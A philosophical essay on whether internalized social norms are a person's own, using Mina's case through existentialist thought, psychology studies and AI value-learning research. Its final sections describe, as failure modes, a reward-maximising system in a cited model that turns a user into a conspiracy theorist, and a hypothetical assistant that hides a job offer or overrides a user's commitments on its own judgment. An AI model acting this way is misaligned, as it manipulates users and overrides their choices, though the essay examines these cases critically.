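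Sometimes the change would also affect what a person does. Heidegger distinguishes two ways of helping someone. One is to take over his affairs, which can make him dependent without his noticing. The other, which Heidegger connects with authenticity, is to help him take care of them himself. People in Mina's town might expect a good daughter to do everything for her father. If Mina has made the duty her own, she might notice that he still likes to cook, and let him do it. The neighbours might think her lazy. She would still be the eldest child who stayed, but she would pay attention to her father as well as to the rule.

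### Sartre on bad faith

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre describes a café waiter who moves a little too quickly and precisely and bends towards the customers a little too eagerly. He is playing at being a waiter. Customers encourage this, and Sartre remarks that a grocer who daydreams offends the buyer because he isn't completely a grocer. But Sartre argues that nobody can be a waiter in the way an inkwell is an inkwell, since the man could choose to stay in bed tomorrow, even if it meant losing his job.

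Sartre thinks that every person has a past, a body and a social position, and must choose what to do about them. Bad faith is self-deception about either these facts or the need to choose. Readers disagree about whether the waiter in Sartre's example is in bad faith, since he may know that he is playing a role. Playing a role seems harmless, and he deceives himself only if he thinks that being a waiter leaves him no choice about getting up at five.

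In Sartre's view, ordinary routine makes this mistake easy. When the alarm clock rings, a man is already getting up by the time he understands what the ringing means, so he never has to notice that he gives the alarm its authority. An internalized norm can work similarly, as when Mina's mother calls from the kitchen and Mina is on the stairs before she has thought about it.

Sartre would judge Teo more harshly than the other theorists do. By Frankfurt's and Christman's tests, the norm behind Teo's guilt is not his own. Sartre would point out that Teo could leave but stays, and would say that by calling his guilt an alien force, Teo avoids seeing that he gives in to it every day. This is too harsh if Teo's guilt is like an addict's craving. But people do sometimes disown a motive as an excuse for acting on it, and a test that relies on what they disown could miss that.

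### What is left to choose with?

In a 1945 lecture, *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre describes a student whose dilemma was much like Mina's. The Germans had killed his brother in 1940, and his mother lived only for him. He wanted to go to England to join the Free French, but she would be desperate if he left. Sartre says that the student couldn't settle the question with any moral doctrine. Christians are told to love their neighbour, but not which neighbour. He couldn't decide by how much he loved his mother either, because only staying would prove that he loved her enough. He could ask for advice, but people usually know roughly what a person will advise, so choosing an adviser would already be choosing an answer. Sartre told him that he was free and had to invent an answer.

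Critics ask what basis the student had for inventing an answer. Taylor argues that choice alone cannot make things matter. If he is right, the student had a dilemma only because both claims already bound him. Furtak also rejects the idea that people invent their own values. He thinks that emotions respond to things that matter, as grief responds to a real loss, and that living authentically requires receptivity as well as will. Mina's father was kind to her, which gives her a reason for her affection that she can discover rather than invent.

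Sartre can reply that the student's reasons were real but that nothing determined how he should weigh them. That seems right about this case, where both reasons were serious and very different, but it doesn't follow that all values depend on choice. The criticism doesn't undermine his remark about advisers. Deferential Mina, for example, keeps asking her father for advice even though she knows he will tell her to stay.

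### Beauvoir on seriousness and situation

Simone de Beauvoir explains in *The Ethics of Ambiguity* (1947) why people would want to deceive themselves about their freedom. To a child, values seem as ready-made as the sky and the trees, and adults seem like gods. Adolescents notice that adults hesitate and contradict one another, and realize that they will have to decide for themselves. Many miss the security of childhood. The person Beauvoir calls the serious man regains that security by treating some cause or rule as unconditionally valuable, whatever anyone thinks of it.

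Beauvoir's serious man need not be conventional, since his cause might be a revolution. Her examples include a colonial administrator who makes an idol of a highway and is willing to let many local people die building it. A road is worth having only if it is worth something to people. A serious Mina might do something similar on a smaller scale. Her parents beg her to take the job, since they can manage without her and would love to visit, but she stays because that is what the eldest child does.

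Beauvoir holds that whether people are at fault for putting up with oppression depends on their situation, meaning the circumstances in which they have to act, including what their upbringing and society allow them to see and do. She says that a woman in a harem who has no means of questioning her society is not at fault for failing to rebel, but that once liberation is possible, it is a fault not to pursue it. Existentialism can still seem to blame the oppressed, since Sartre wrote in 1943 that even a slave in chains is free. Beauvoir recalled asking him a few years earlier what freedom a woman shut up in a harem could have.

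*The Second Sex* (1949) applies this to women more generally. Beauvoir describes how girls learn to be passive and how women come to depend on men, but she thinks some women are complicit. A dependent woman may get protection and money, and she avoids the strain of justifying her own life. This complicity doesn't require false consciousness, because a woman can know that she is a man's equal and still be glad to leave the decisions to him. Beauvoir calls this passivity a moral fault if the woman consents to it and oppression if others inflict it on her.

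This answers much of the charge, because it excuses people who have no real alternative. It works less well for people who have an alternative but can barely see it. A bus leaves Mina's town every morning, but a girl who has never met a woman who took it may not think that she could take it herself. A marriage can also involve both consent and pressure, and an outsider will find it hard to tell how much of each. Benefiting from a norm does not prove complicity either. The Pirzadi woman who thinks modesty is nonsense and veils for the income from the shrine is not deceiving herself. Beauvoir's distinction is probably more useful to a woman thinking about her own life than to someone assigning blame.

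### Can any norm be held authentically?

If authenticity depends on how people hold a norm, it may seem to permit any norm. Kierkegaard wrote that a man who prays to an idol with his whole heart prays more truly than one who prays to the true God in a false spirit. By the same reasoning, a man who persecutes his neighbours with his whole heart might count as authentic.

Theodor Adorno, a German philosopher and sociologist, attacked existentialist talk on these grounds in *The Jargon of Authenticity* (1964). He complained that in post-war Germany, words like "authentic", "commitment" and "encounter" made speakers sound profound whatever they were defending. He remarked that by Heidegger's standard even a torturer could claim to be authentic, if he was truly a torturer. The charge was pointed because Heidegger had joined the Nazi party in 1933. Adorno also thought that Heidegger mistook the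 effects of a particular economy, in which factory workers have good reason to feel interchangeable because they are easily replaced, for a permanent feature of human life.

Adorno is right that authenticity is not a moral standard, and that people who use the word as praise often assume one without saying so. Furtak, who is much more sympathetic to existentialism, agrees with a critic who calls Heidegger's account "extraordinarily abstract and formal". But this is not an objection to a test of whether a value is a person's own. A torturer's cruelty can be his own, and we may blame him more for it for that reason.

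Sartre and Beauvoir tried to derive some moral content from freedom. Beauvoir argues that to will oneself free is also to will others free, because a person's projects fail unless other free people take them up. A torturer would then be contradicting himself. But he might need only the free admiration of his colleagues, not the freedom of his prisoners. To rule out torture, Beauvoir needs to add that everyone's freedom matters equally, which a torturer could deny without deceiving himself about his own freedom.

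The existentialist test excludes some norms indirectly. Suppose Mina's parents taught her that a girl's plans matter less than her brother's, and that this is a fact of nature, so girls have nothing to decide. She can't accept all of this and also recognize that she herself gives the norm authority over her life. But the test excludes the norm for denying her freedom to choose, not for demeaning her. If her brother said that he simply prefers a world in which women serve him, and accepted full responsibility for that preference, he would pass the test.

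### Endorsing what one does

A person can endorse a norm and still be inauthentic in the existentialist sense. Suppose Mina tells a friend that the eldest stays, that everyone knows this, and that she is glad of it. She is satisfied with her sense of duty, so by Frankfurt's test it is her own. Heidegger would distrust her satisfaction, because he thinks people who hand their lives over to das Man are often tranquil and feel that everything is "in the best of order" (quoted in Knowles).

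Another Mina, just as content, says that she could go, that nothing about being the eldest forces her to stay, and that she is staying. The two women have the same value and approve of it equally, but only the second sees herself as responsible for living by it. The value can still be the first woman's own. The colonial administrator's devotion to his highway seems as much his own as any value, even though he denies that he helped give it its importance. Existentialists have therefore identified a way in which people can fail to take responsibility for values that are already theirs.

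This also means that authenticity can't replace a historical test. Unsuspecting Mina might choose authentically by Sartre's standard, admitting that she is free to leave and blaming nobody, yet decide to stay because of the story her parents made up.

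## Psychological evidence on internalized norms

Philosophers can stipulate that one Mina endorses her duty and another only defers to her father, but psychologists have to detect such differences in real people, who may all write much the same letter. Some psychologists have tried to measure how far people endorse the norms they follow. Others have studied how people decide which traits belong to someone's true self, and the results give philosophers a reason to distrust some of their own examples.

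### Degrees of internalization

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out in the 1980s, treats internalization as a matter of degree. It distinguishes four ways a norm can regulate what someone does. In Mina's case, they might look like this.

- External regulation: she stays because her uncles would be angry if she left.
- Introjected regulation: she stays because she would be ashamed of herself if she left.
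- Identified regulation: she stays because she thinks it important that her parents have someone with them.
- Integrated regulation: she thinks it important, and has also worked out how it fits with her other values, such as fairness between siblings.

Sheldon (2006) describes external motivation as not internalized, introjected motivation as partially internalized and identified motivation as fully internalized. Psychologists usually add intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is enjoyable. For example, Mina might enjoy her parents' company.

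People who care about a norm tend to feel guilty when they break it, so Mina's guilt at the thought of leaving doesn't show that she has merely introjected her duty. She has introjected it if she stays to avoid the guilt, as her cousin Teo does.

To measure these differences, researchers list reasons of each kind for doing something and ask people how true each reason is of them. They may then combine the ratings into a single index. A common formula doubles the intrinsic score, adds the identified score, and subtracts the introjected score and twice the external score. The index is convenient but loses information, because a woman who says that every reason is very true of her gets the same score, zero, as a woman who says that none of them is.

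### Why children do homework and keep promises

Ryan and Connell (1989), in *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization*, asked children why they did their homework and tried to do well in school, then turned the answers into a questionnaire for 355 children aged roughly eight to twelve. If the kinds of reason form a scale, neighbouring kinds should occur together more often than distant ones. Children who did homework because the teacher would yell were somewhat more likely to say they would be ashamed not to do it (a correlation of .30, where 1 is a perfect match). They were only slightly more likely to say they wanted to learn (.12), and less likely to say homework was fun (−.16).

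Ryan and Connell then tested the questionnaire on three more groups of children in New York State (112 urban, 156 suburban and 450 rural). The predicted ordering appeared in all three and accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the squared correlations. This is good support for the scale, but it overstates the fit a little, because they had already dropped reasons that didn't fit the pattern in the first group.

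The children's reasons also predicted how they reacted to failure. Those who gave introjected reasons reported trying hard, as did those who gave identified ones, but introjected reasons had the strongest link with worry and self-criticism after doing badly.

A second project covered norms more like Mina's, such as keeping a promise to a friend and not hitting people. The questionnaire left out enjoyment, since it would be an odd reason for not hitting people. Among 268 urban schoolchildren, empathy correlated at .34 with identified reasons and .31 with introjected ones, but only .10 with external ones. Among 214 suburban high-school students, only identified reasons correlated significantly with principled moral reasoning, and the correlation was small (.20).

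Introjected and identified reasons overlapped heavily for these moral norms. In two rural samples the correlations between them were .68 and .69, and correcting for measurement error raised them to nearly .9. The students who would feel bad about breaking a promise were mostly the same students who thought promises mattered. So it may be hard to distinguish Teo, with a questionnaire, from a cousin who feels just as guilty and also believes in the duty.

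### Religious belief

Religion is a useful case because people in one congregation share many norms but may hold them in very different ways. In *Two Types of Religious Internalization*, Ryan, Rigby and King (1993) compared believers who had introjected their religion, meaning they followed it under pressure to win their own or others' approval, with believers who had adopted it as a personal value. Self-determination theory predicts better mental health in the second group, and results from four Christian samples broadly supported this.

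The same research also found that evangelical teenagers scored higher than a comparison group on both introjection and identification. So the two are not opposites, and a devout community may strengthen both. A girl can attend church both because she believes wholeheartedly in what it teaches and because she dreads disapproving of herself if she misses a service, so it may be a mistake to look for a single real motive.

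*Effects of religion and type of religious internalization on the mental health* (2006) is a study of 82 Muslim and 37 Christian students from four high schools in Shiraz, Iran. Scores on all four parts of a general health questionnaire differed significantly by type of internalization, but only scores for physical symptoms differed significantly by religion. This result fits procedural theories, though with only 37 Christians the study could easily have missed modest differences between the religions.

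Hardy, Nelson and colleagues (2022) combined five American studies of religious adolescents and their parents, with 2,982 participants in total, and developed a twelve-item scale for external, introjected and identified religious motivation. Identified motivation generally predicted more helpful behaviour and well-being, and less antisocial behaviour and mental illness. External motivation mostly predicted the reverse.

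### Self-concordant goals

Goals can also be more or less a person's own. Sheldon and Elliot call a goal self-concordant when it fits the person's developing interests and core values. In *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being* (1999), they argued that people put more sustained effort into such goals and so are more likely to reach them. They also argued that reaching these goals does more for people's well-being, because people have more daily experiences of autonomy, competence and closeness to others along the way. This model fitted three sets of data that followed people over time.

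*Study Sheldon & Elliot (1999)*, in the World Database of Happiness, describes a sample of 169 American students who each listed ten things they were typically trying to do in daily life. They rated their reasons for each, starting with "because somebody else wants you to or because the situation demands it". Three times during the semester, they also rated how well they were doing at each goal, from 1 to 9. A second sample of 73 students named three goals each.

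Following students over time is an advantage, because a student who gives her reasons in September can't be adjusting them to fit how things turned out in December. But the researchers used the students' stated reasons to infer whether the goals fitted their core values, with no independent check, and the students also judged their own progress. A student who likes to think well of herself might report good reasons and good progress, whatever her goals were.

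### What the ratings can miss

The studies show that people hold the same norm in measurably different ways, and that these differences correlate with others, such as how anxious people are. This counts against the view that every value society gives us is equally an imposition. It also helps identify someone like Teo, who would presumably rate shame high and personal importance low.

Unsuspecting Mina, however, would fill in the questionnaire exactly as endorsing Mina does, because she sincerely believes that her duty is important and doesn't know about the invented aunt. Olivia, whose parents raised her to think that women are naturally subservient, might say that serving her husband is very important to her and that she enjoys it, which would give her an excellent score.

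Ryan and Connell claimed to measure only the reasons people are willing to endorse, not the real causes of their behaviour. They also warned that people may distort their reports of introjection, and that clinical methods often reveal it better. In a study they cite, introjected reasons predicted better than other reasons whether children would exaggerate how good they were at schoolwork. If children with introjected reasons also exaggerate how much they want to learn, the scale will miss some of them.

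High-school students who gave identified reasons for moral behaviour tended to have fewer anti-establishment attitudes (a correlation of −.24). This minor finding is open to two interpretations. The students may have understood the point of the norms and so seen less to rebel against, or their upbringing may have taught them both to value the norms and to trust the people who enforce them.

The links with well-being don't show whether a value is a person's own either. A whistle-blower may be miserable because of a commitment that is entirely hers, and an implanted value can make someone happier. One-time surveys also leave the direction of cause unclear. In one of Ryan and Connell's samples, students who felt better with their mothers tended to give more identified reasons for behaving well (correlation .27). A warm home could make a child both happier and more willing to adopt her parents'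 values, without either causing the other.

Integrated regulation sounds closest to what philosophers mean by a value of one's own, but neither Ryan and Connell's questionnaire nor the scale for religious motivation measures it. To integrate a norm is to accept it and fit it together with one's other values, which is much like being satisfied with it in Frankfurt's sense. Better measurement wouldn't remove the philosophical difficulty that a sufficiently thorough hypnotist could produce this state overnight.

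Self-determination theorists might reply that integration is a process as well as a result, and that it needs the right surroundings. Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994) hold in *Facilitating Internalization* that social context influences whether people merely introject a rule or take it in more fully. Ryan and Connell cite a finding that children whose parents were positively involved and supported their autonomy gave more autonomous reasons for doing schoolwork. If this holds generally, a person's present reasons are some evidence about her past, which a historical theorist can use. The evidence is weakest for homes that are both kind and deceptive. Mina's parents, for example, may have listened to her patiently and let her make many of her own decisions, but also lied about the aunt.

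### Where people locate the true self

Readers may place Huck Finn's kindness in his true self only because they approve of it, and psychologists have tested whether people generally judge others this way. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) described people who had changed, such as a deadbeat father who became a loving one or the reverse, and asked participants what part of the person had caused the change. Participants could choose the "true self", defined as the deepest and most essential aspect of someone's being, or the "surface self", defined as the things the person had learned from society or others. They were more likely to choose the true self when they thought the change was good.

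The choice between these answers closely resembles the question about Mina, because it contrasts what is deepest in a person with what society has taught her. In a second study, liberals and conservatives each tended to see a person's true self in changes towards the values they themselves held.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, fixed their methods and analysis in advance and repeated both studies with 803 Americans, compared with 130 and 201 participants in the originals. About 65% of participants attributed the change to the true self when someone overcame alcoholism, but only about 35% did when someone became an alcoholic. Across all the moral examples, participants rated how much each change reflected the true self on a nine-point scale. Good changes averaged 6.8 and bad changes 5.2.

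Lee and Feldman report these effects as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains once other factors in the design are set aside. The moral quality of the change had a large effect on the forced choice between true and surface self, at .20, though this was only about half the original figure of .39. The political effect was much larger than in the original study, at .35 compared with .04. Liberals rated changes in a liberal direction 6.1 and changes in a conservative direction 4.9, while conservatives rated them 5.6 and 6.6.

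In the forced choice, however, participants' answers did not clearly depend on whether someone had become a better or a worse romantic partner, and they attributed a boss's change for the worse to his true self more often than a change for the better. Overall, they attributed bad changes to the true self slightly more than half the time. Moral approval therefore affects judgments about the true self considerably but does not fully determine them.

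*The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman's review of this research, reports that people, even misanthropes, see a good true self in others as well as in themselves. At the time of the review, the only manipulation that had removed this tendency was telling participants outright that someone's true self was bad. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* found the same tendency in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, whose cultures put more weight on relationships than American culture does. That is a fair range, but Strohminger concedes to her critics in *'True self' Journal Club* that it does not show that the belief is universal.

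*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports five experiments indicating that the belief that people's true selves are good also influences what people think someone values, and whether they think he is weak-willed or deserves blame.

### The threat to philosophers' examples

Philosophers test theories of autonomy against examples such as Hill's deferential wife, Benson's college student and Olivia. If a theory implies that Olivia's belief in her subservience is her own, many readers feel that the theory must be wrong. But most of these readers also think the belief is false and harmful. The experiments suggest that their disapproval alone could produce the feeling, even if Olivia holds the belief exactly as other people hold values that are plainly theirs.

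A reader who shares Stoljar's feminist intuition may be detecting a bad norm rather than a lack of autonomy. The same problem arises for anyone who feels certain that a devout housewife is living by her own values, since a conservative reader could reach that verdict because he approves of the norm she follows.

Defenders of strong substantive theories can accept the experimental results but deny that they are a problem. If certain contents prevent a value from being a person's own, then people's judgments should respond to content. But liberals and conservatives disagree about which contents are good, so they can't all be judging correctly which values are a person's own. Defenders must therefore argue both that their own moral views are correct and that a bad value is less a person's own. People's intuitions were supposed to be evidence for the second claim, so defenders can't also use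 that claim to show that the intuitions are reliable.

Philosophers may be less susceptible to this because they think harder about such cases. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics discusses Knobe's example of Pierpont, a man who is attracted to other men and whose church has taught him that acting on this is wrong. Members of the public tend to say that his desires reveal his real self, whereas most philosophers have held views that imply his deep commitments do. Many philosophers seem to follow their theories here, even against what they would probably prefer for him. But they may be less disciplined about the deferential wife, because many of them have no theory to begin with and are looking for one that fits the verdict.

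A better reply is that the experiments use slightly different cases from the ones philosophers discuss. Participants read a sentence or two about a stranger, without learning how he came to change or what he thought about it. With so little information, they may fall back on a general assumption that people are good deep down. A philosopher's example usually describes the person's reasoning and upbringing, and these details could outweigh that assumption.

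One of Lee and Feldman's additions partly supports this reply. When participants rated the true self and the surface self on separate scales from 0 to 100, they still connected good changes more strongly with the true self (68, compared with 55 for bad changes). But their surface-self ratings for good and bad changes were almost identical, at 47 and 48. People apparently thought that changes they disapproved of were less deep, but not that they came more from society. So readers may be fairly reliable when they judge that society has taught Olivia to be subservient, even if they are less reliable when they judge that the belief isn't really hers.

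The more participants thought a change agreed with social norms, the more they also tended to think it reflected the true self, so they didn't share the existentialists' suspicion of conformity. The correlations were small, mostly between .1 and .2 when Lee and Feldman averaged over the examples. People also tended to think changes in line with social norms were morally better, and their approval of a change may explain both judgments.

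### Changing the value and keeping the history

Philosophers can check their intuitions by changing what a person in an example values and keeping everything else the same. If their verdict changes too, it probably depended on the value. JoJo and his generous sister allow this test because the dictator raised them both by the same methods.

In examples of manipulation, the intuition behind historical theories doesn't seem to depend on disapproving of the values in question. The devotion to philosophy that the dean gave Beth is hardly a vice, yet most people still feel that it isn't hers. They would probably feel the same if he had made her more generous, though they might mind less.

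Examples of oppression are less convincing. Suppose Olivia has a neighbour whose parents taught her, just as early and insistently, that women are men's equals. The neighbour has never questioned this and couldn't seriously imagine giving it up. Few people would deny that this belief is her own, so their verdict on Olivia seems to depend on what she believes.

Stoljar could answer that the two women differ in more than the content of their beliefs. A woman who learns that women are inferior may also learn to discount her own doubts, which makes the lesson harder to question, while one who learns that she is anyone's equal has more reason to take her doubts seriously, including doubts about equality. This is psychologically plausible and would explain why the two beliefs deserve different verdicts. But because it concerns a lesson's effect on confidence, it supports theories about self-worth,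 like Benson's later one, more than it supports a ban on certain contents. The effect also needs checking in each case, because a woman can believe that men should lead and still argue confidently with every man in her family.

Mina's opinion of her own true self can be biased too. Lee and Feldman asked participants how morally good their own true selves were, and the average rating was 83 out of 100, compared with 72 for other people's true selves. If somebody asks Mina whether the real Mina wants to stay or go, she may pick whichever wish she thinks is better, and her parents strongly influenced that judgment. The same could happen when she rates her reasons on a questionnaire.

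Her friends are no more neutral. A career adviser who admires ambition may think Mina is expressing her real values when she talks about the job, while her uncle may think so when she talks about her parents. Each of them could imagine that Mina grew up in a family of emigrants who taught her, just as firmly, that the eldest child goes abroad. If the adviser would then call her departure her own choice, he probably objected to her letter because he wanted her to take the job.

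## Inferring a person's own values from norm-following choices

Mina's letter records one choice. An AI assistant that learns what she wants from her behaviour might have a record of many more, such as ten years of train tickets home for Sunday lunch and every job advert she has scrolled past. But Teo, who stays only because of a guilt he despises, could have left the same record.

Economists call what they infer from people's choices "revealed preferences", and many AI systems learn from people in a similar way. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that such preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. They point out that when someone puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or other people are pressing her, which is Mina's case in reverse.

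### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before reading Mina's letter, an observer assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses, that the norm is Mina's own and that it isn't. To update on new evidence, the observer multiplies each probability by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true (the likelihood), then rescales the two results so that they add up to 1.

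Suppose Mina would turn the job down with probability 0.9 under either hypothesis. After the letter, multiplying each hypothesis's prior of 0.5 by 0.9 gives 0.45, which rescales to 0.5. A hundred more choices that both hypotheses predict equally well would also leave the probability at 0.5.

The observer now asks Mina how she learned the norm. Mina says that her parents explained their reasons, let her argue, and put up with her disagreeing for most of the year she was sixteen. The observer thinks Mina would give an answer like this with probability 0.8 if the norm is her own and 0.3 if it isn't. The probability that it is her own rises to

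(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

But Mina's parents may have socialized her so thoroughly that she would say this whether or not the norm is her own. Perhaps they allowed only arguments they knew they would win, and often told her how open-minded their home was. The likelihood of her answer is then 0.8 on both hypotheses, so it is not evidence either way and the probability returns to 0.5. If the observer thinks there is an even chance of such an upbringing in cases where the norm isn't her own, the likelihood of her answer in those cases is 0.55, and the probability that the norm is her own is about 0.59.

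Small errors in likelihoods add up when a system has a long record of someone's choices. Suppose it assigns each norm-following choice a probability of 0.9 if the norm is Mina's own and 0.8 if it isn't. After thirty such choices, it will be about 97% sure that the norm is hers, even if the choices were no evidence of that.

Choices that the norm doesn't govern can be more informative, but they are hard to interpret. If Mina's brother moved in with their parents and the neighbours agreed that he had taken over her duty, Teo, in her place, would leave at once. But Mina might leave too, if she had always valued her parents having someone with them.

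### What evidence each test needs

The likelihoods also depend on what "her own" means. On Frankfurt's test, how Mina learned her duty doesn't matter, so her answer about her childhood is at best indirect evidence. The observer has to choose a test before knowing what to ask.

| Test | What the observer needs to find out | What could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Present attitudes | Whether Mina wants the duty to move her and thinks it worth living by | Resignation can look like contentment |
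| History | How Mina acquired the duty, and whether she would repudiate it if she knew | Mina may not know the history herself |
| Skills | Whether Mina notices discontent, imagines other lives and acts on her conclusions | She may recite good reasons that she never uses |
| Answerability | How Mina responds when someone challenges the duty | Shy people say little, and some people have borrowed reasons |
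| Options | What would happen to Mina if she tried to leave | Options show how much control she has, which is a different matter from ownership |

Knowing what options a person had still helps in interpreting the other evidence. If Mina knows that her father will never let her travel, we can infer very little about her attitudes from her staying at home, because she would stay whatever she valued.

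A person's history is the hardest evidence to get. Unsuspecting Mina would describe her childhood sincerely but be wrong about the aunt, so the observer would have to question her parents or read their letters. Concern for her autonomy would hardly justify such a serious intrusion. Even an accurate history may not be enough, since Benson's student could review hers and feel no alienation.

A theorist who thinks that certain norms can never be a person's own can judge from the wording of such a norm that it isn't Mina's own, without any evidence about her. This view would suit a developer who wanted to give an AI system a list of suspect norms, but if the list was wrong about Mina, she couldn't correct the mistake by explaining why she follows the norm.

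### Asking for the value behind the rule

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act according to what people want or value. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed interviewing people instead of relying on their choices. Drawing on Charles Taylor, they defined values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are "merely instrumental". For example, someone picking a restaurant to catch up with an old friend in needs it to be open, but she values the intimacy it allows.

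When asked about their values, people tend to give goals, norms, rules or slogans. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore built a chatbot on GPT-4, then a leading model, to find out what people pay attention to when they choose. If someone stated a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule was meant to make possible. It could also ask about a time they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it. It then wrote a "values card" that they could edit. If Mina said that the eldest stays, her card might be about noticing when her father is lonely, which would separate her care for him from the rule.

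The researchers tried this method on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, using three contentious questions. One was how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% produced a card describing a value. Merging duplicates left 85 values. Participants also read stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether those people had become wiser. Majority agreement on these judgments produced 100 links between values. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

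These are good results for separating values from slogans, but they measure present attitudes. The chatbot asked about occasions when people had lived by a value, not about how they came to hold it. Olivia, whose parents raised her to be subservient, might get a card about anticipating her husband's needs and feel very well represented by it. Votes on which value is wiser don't show whether a value is a person's own either, because they record what other people think is better. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was entirely American and that GPT-4's stories may have biased the votes.

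All three researchers then joined the larger group that wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*. It calls for "thick models of value", which have enough structure to distinguish values from tastes, fads and addictions. Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to provide that structure:

- limit what can count as a value, for example to criteria that are part of living well;
- require a connection to real practices, such as a community's acceptance of a norm;
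- check values for some uncontroversial kind of fitness, such as remaining useful from many points of view;
- accept a new value only if it improves on an earlier one, for example by correcting an error in it.

The requirement of improvement comes closest to testing whether a value is a person's own, because one version of it judges the change from that person's point of view. If Mina can say what her new understanding of her duty corrects in the one she had at twelve, she has done part of what Meyers's theory requires. An imposed norm can meet the other requirements more easily. For example, the whole town accepts that the eldest stays, and Olivia thinks that serving her husband is part of living well. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical".

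### Preferences that change under influence

An assistant can also change the values it is trying to learn. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled this with reward functions, which score each action by how much a person favours it. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. If the system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores being shown more of them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

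Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them. Over three rounds, leaving him alone totals 30. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100, then 100, then 100, for a total of 100, so the system converts him. A system that used Bob's initial preferences would leave him alone. But if it started with Bob after his conversion, it would try to keep him a conspiracy theorist, even if he later changed his mind. An assistant that learned Mina's values when she was twenty could likewise hold her to her duty even if her values later changed.

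Carroll and colleagues then describe Diana, who is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but is glad of the nudges once she is exercising. Her scores are identical to Bob's, but many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of someone's preferences may not be enough to show which of them should count. Philosophers make a similar objection to structural theories of ownership. But the example doesn't show that history makes the difference. People could be judging the two cases differently because exercise is good for people and conspiracy theories aren't, and observers tend to attribute whatever they approve of to a person's true self.

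Bob also has no direct way in the model to say what he thinks of the change itself. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people score changes in their own preferences might capture autonomy better. Christman's historical test would need something like these scores.

They compared eight rules for deciding which preferences a system should satisfy, such as the person's initial ones, her final ones, or those she would have had without the system. Each rule either risked letting the system influence people in undesirable ways or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. The most cautious rule lets a system act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences she could come to have. Under this rule, the system would leave both Bob and Diana alone.

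### Norms that change around the person

Two papers from 2026 look at changing norms in whole communities. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, take up the problem of lock-in. In their mathematical model, a user gradually adapts to the norms around her, while her assistant pulls her back towards its record of her past values. If the norms move at a steady speed *v*, she ends up behind them by

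(*v* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*),

where *w* is how fast she adapts, *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls her, and *λ* is how fast it updates its record. With their default settings, *α* and *λ* are equal, so the assistant doubles her lag. They propose that an assistant should weaken its pull when its user falls behind, and update its record faster.

The model uses no human data. It treats fitting in with the surrounding norms as a benefit to the user, so Olivia would do very well in a town that agreed with her parents. Tomašev and colleagues say that this isn't an ethical recommendation, and that people may sometimes have a moral duty to resist their society. But the model doesn't distinguish a woman who can't keep up with her town's new customs from one who has thought about them and rejected them.

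*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the norms a community currently enforces as what an AI system must align with. The researchers put an AI agent into a group of agents whose members followed a made-up norm, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because", and refused to share their reasoning with anyone who didn't. The newcomer had to work out the norm by watching and taking part. When the group also had pointless habits that nobody enforced, newcomers copied those too, even when the researchers penalized them for it.

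An assistant with this weakness might conclude that eldest daughters in Mina's town must stay at home and also wear grey coats, because most of them do both. The norms in these experiments were artificial, so the results may not carry over to real towns. But even an assistant that learned every norm in town would know only what people expect of Mina, and would still have to find out whether she agrees with them.

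### Three policies and their errors

If the employer abroad writes again, Mina's assistant will have to decide what to do with the message. It could treat the norm as her own value, discount it, or stay uncertain and ask her.

If the assistant counts the norm as one of Mina's own values, it files the message where she won't look. Mina loses little if she has thought about her duty and stands by it. But if she stays because she learned that a girl's plans matter less than her brother's, the assistant has hidden one of her few chances to leave. If most daughters in the town use the same assistant, fewer of them will leave, and the norm will seem even more natural. The policy can entrench oppression without anyone noticing, because the assistant will treat every daughter who stays as confirmation that it was right.

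If the assistant discounts the norm, it puts the message at the top of her inbox and stops reminding her about her father's hospital appointments. If the duty is her own, the assistant is then overriding a sincere commitment. Developers are most likely to make this mistake about norms they dislike. Even if the duty isn't her own, it may still be good for her, and the assistant may have no right to override it.

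Asking seems more respectful, but it takes time and can steer Mina's answers. Fifteen minutes is not long to spend on one value, but she follows hundreds of norms. If the assistant asks daughters why they stay but never asks sons why they leave, it implies that only staying needs an excuse. The assistant may also suggest an answer, which Mina accepts because she is busy, and then record it as her value. Edelman and colleagues warn that, after a long exchange, it becomes hard to tell what a user would have said for herself from what she merely accepted.

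Asking Mina a question is worthwhile only if her answer could change what the assistant does and would probably differ depending on whether the norm is her own. If her upbringing was as thorough as in the worked example, a question about her childhood would burden her and leave the probability at 0.5. It might be better to ask what she would do if her brother moved in.

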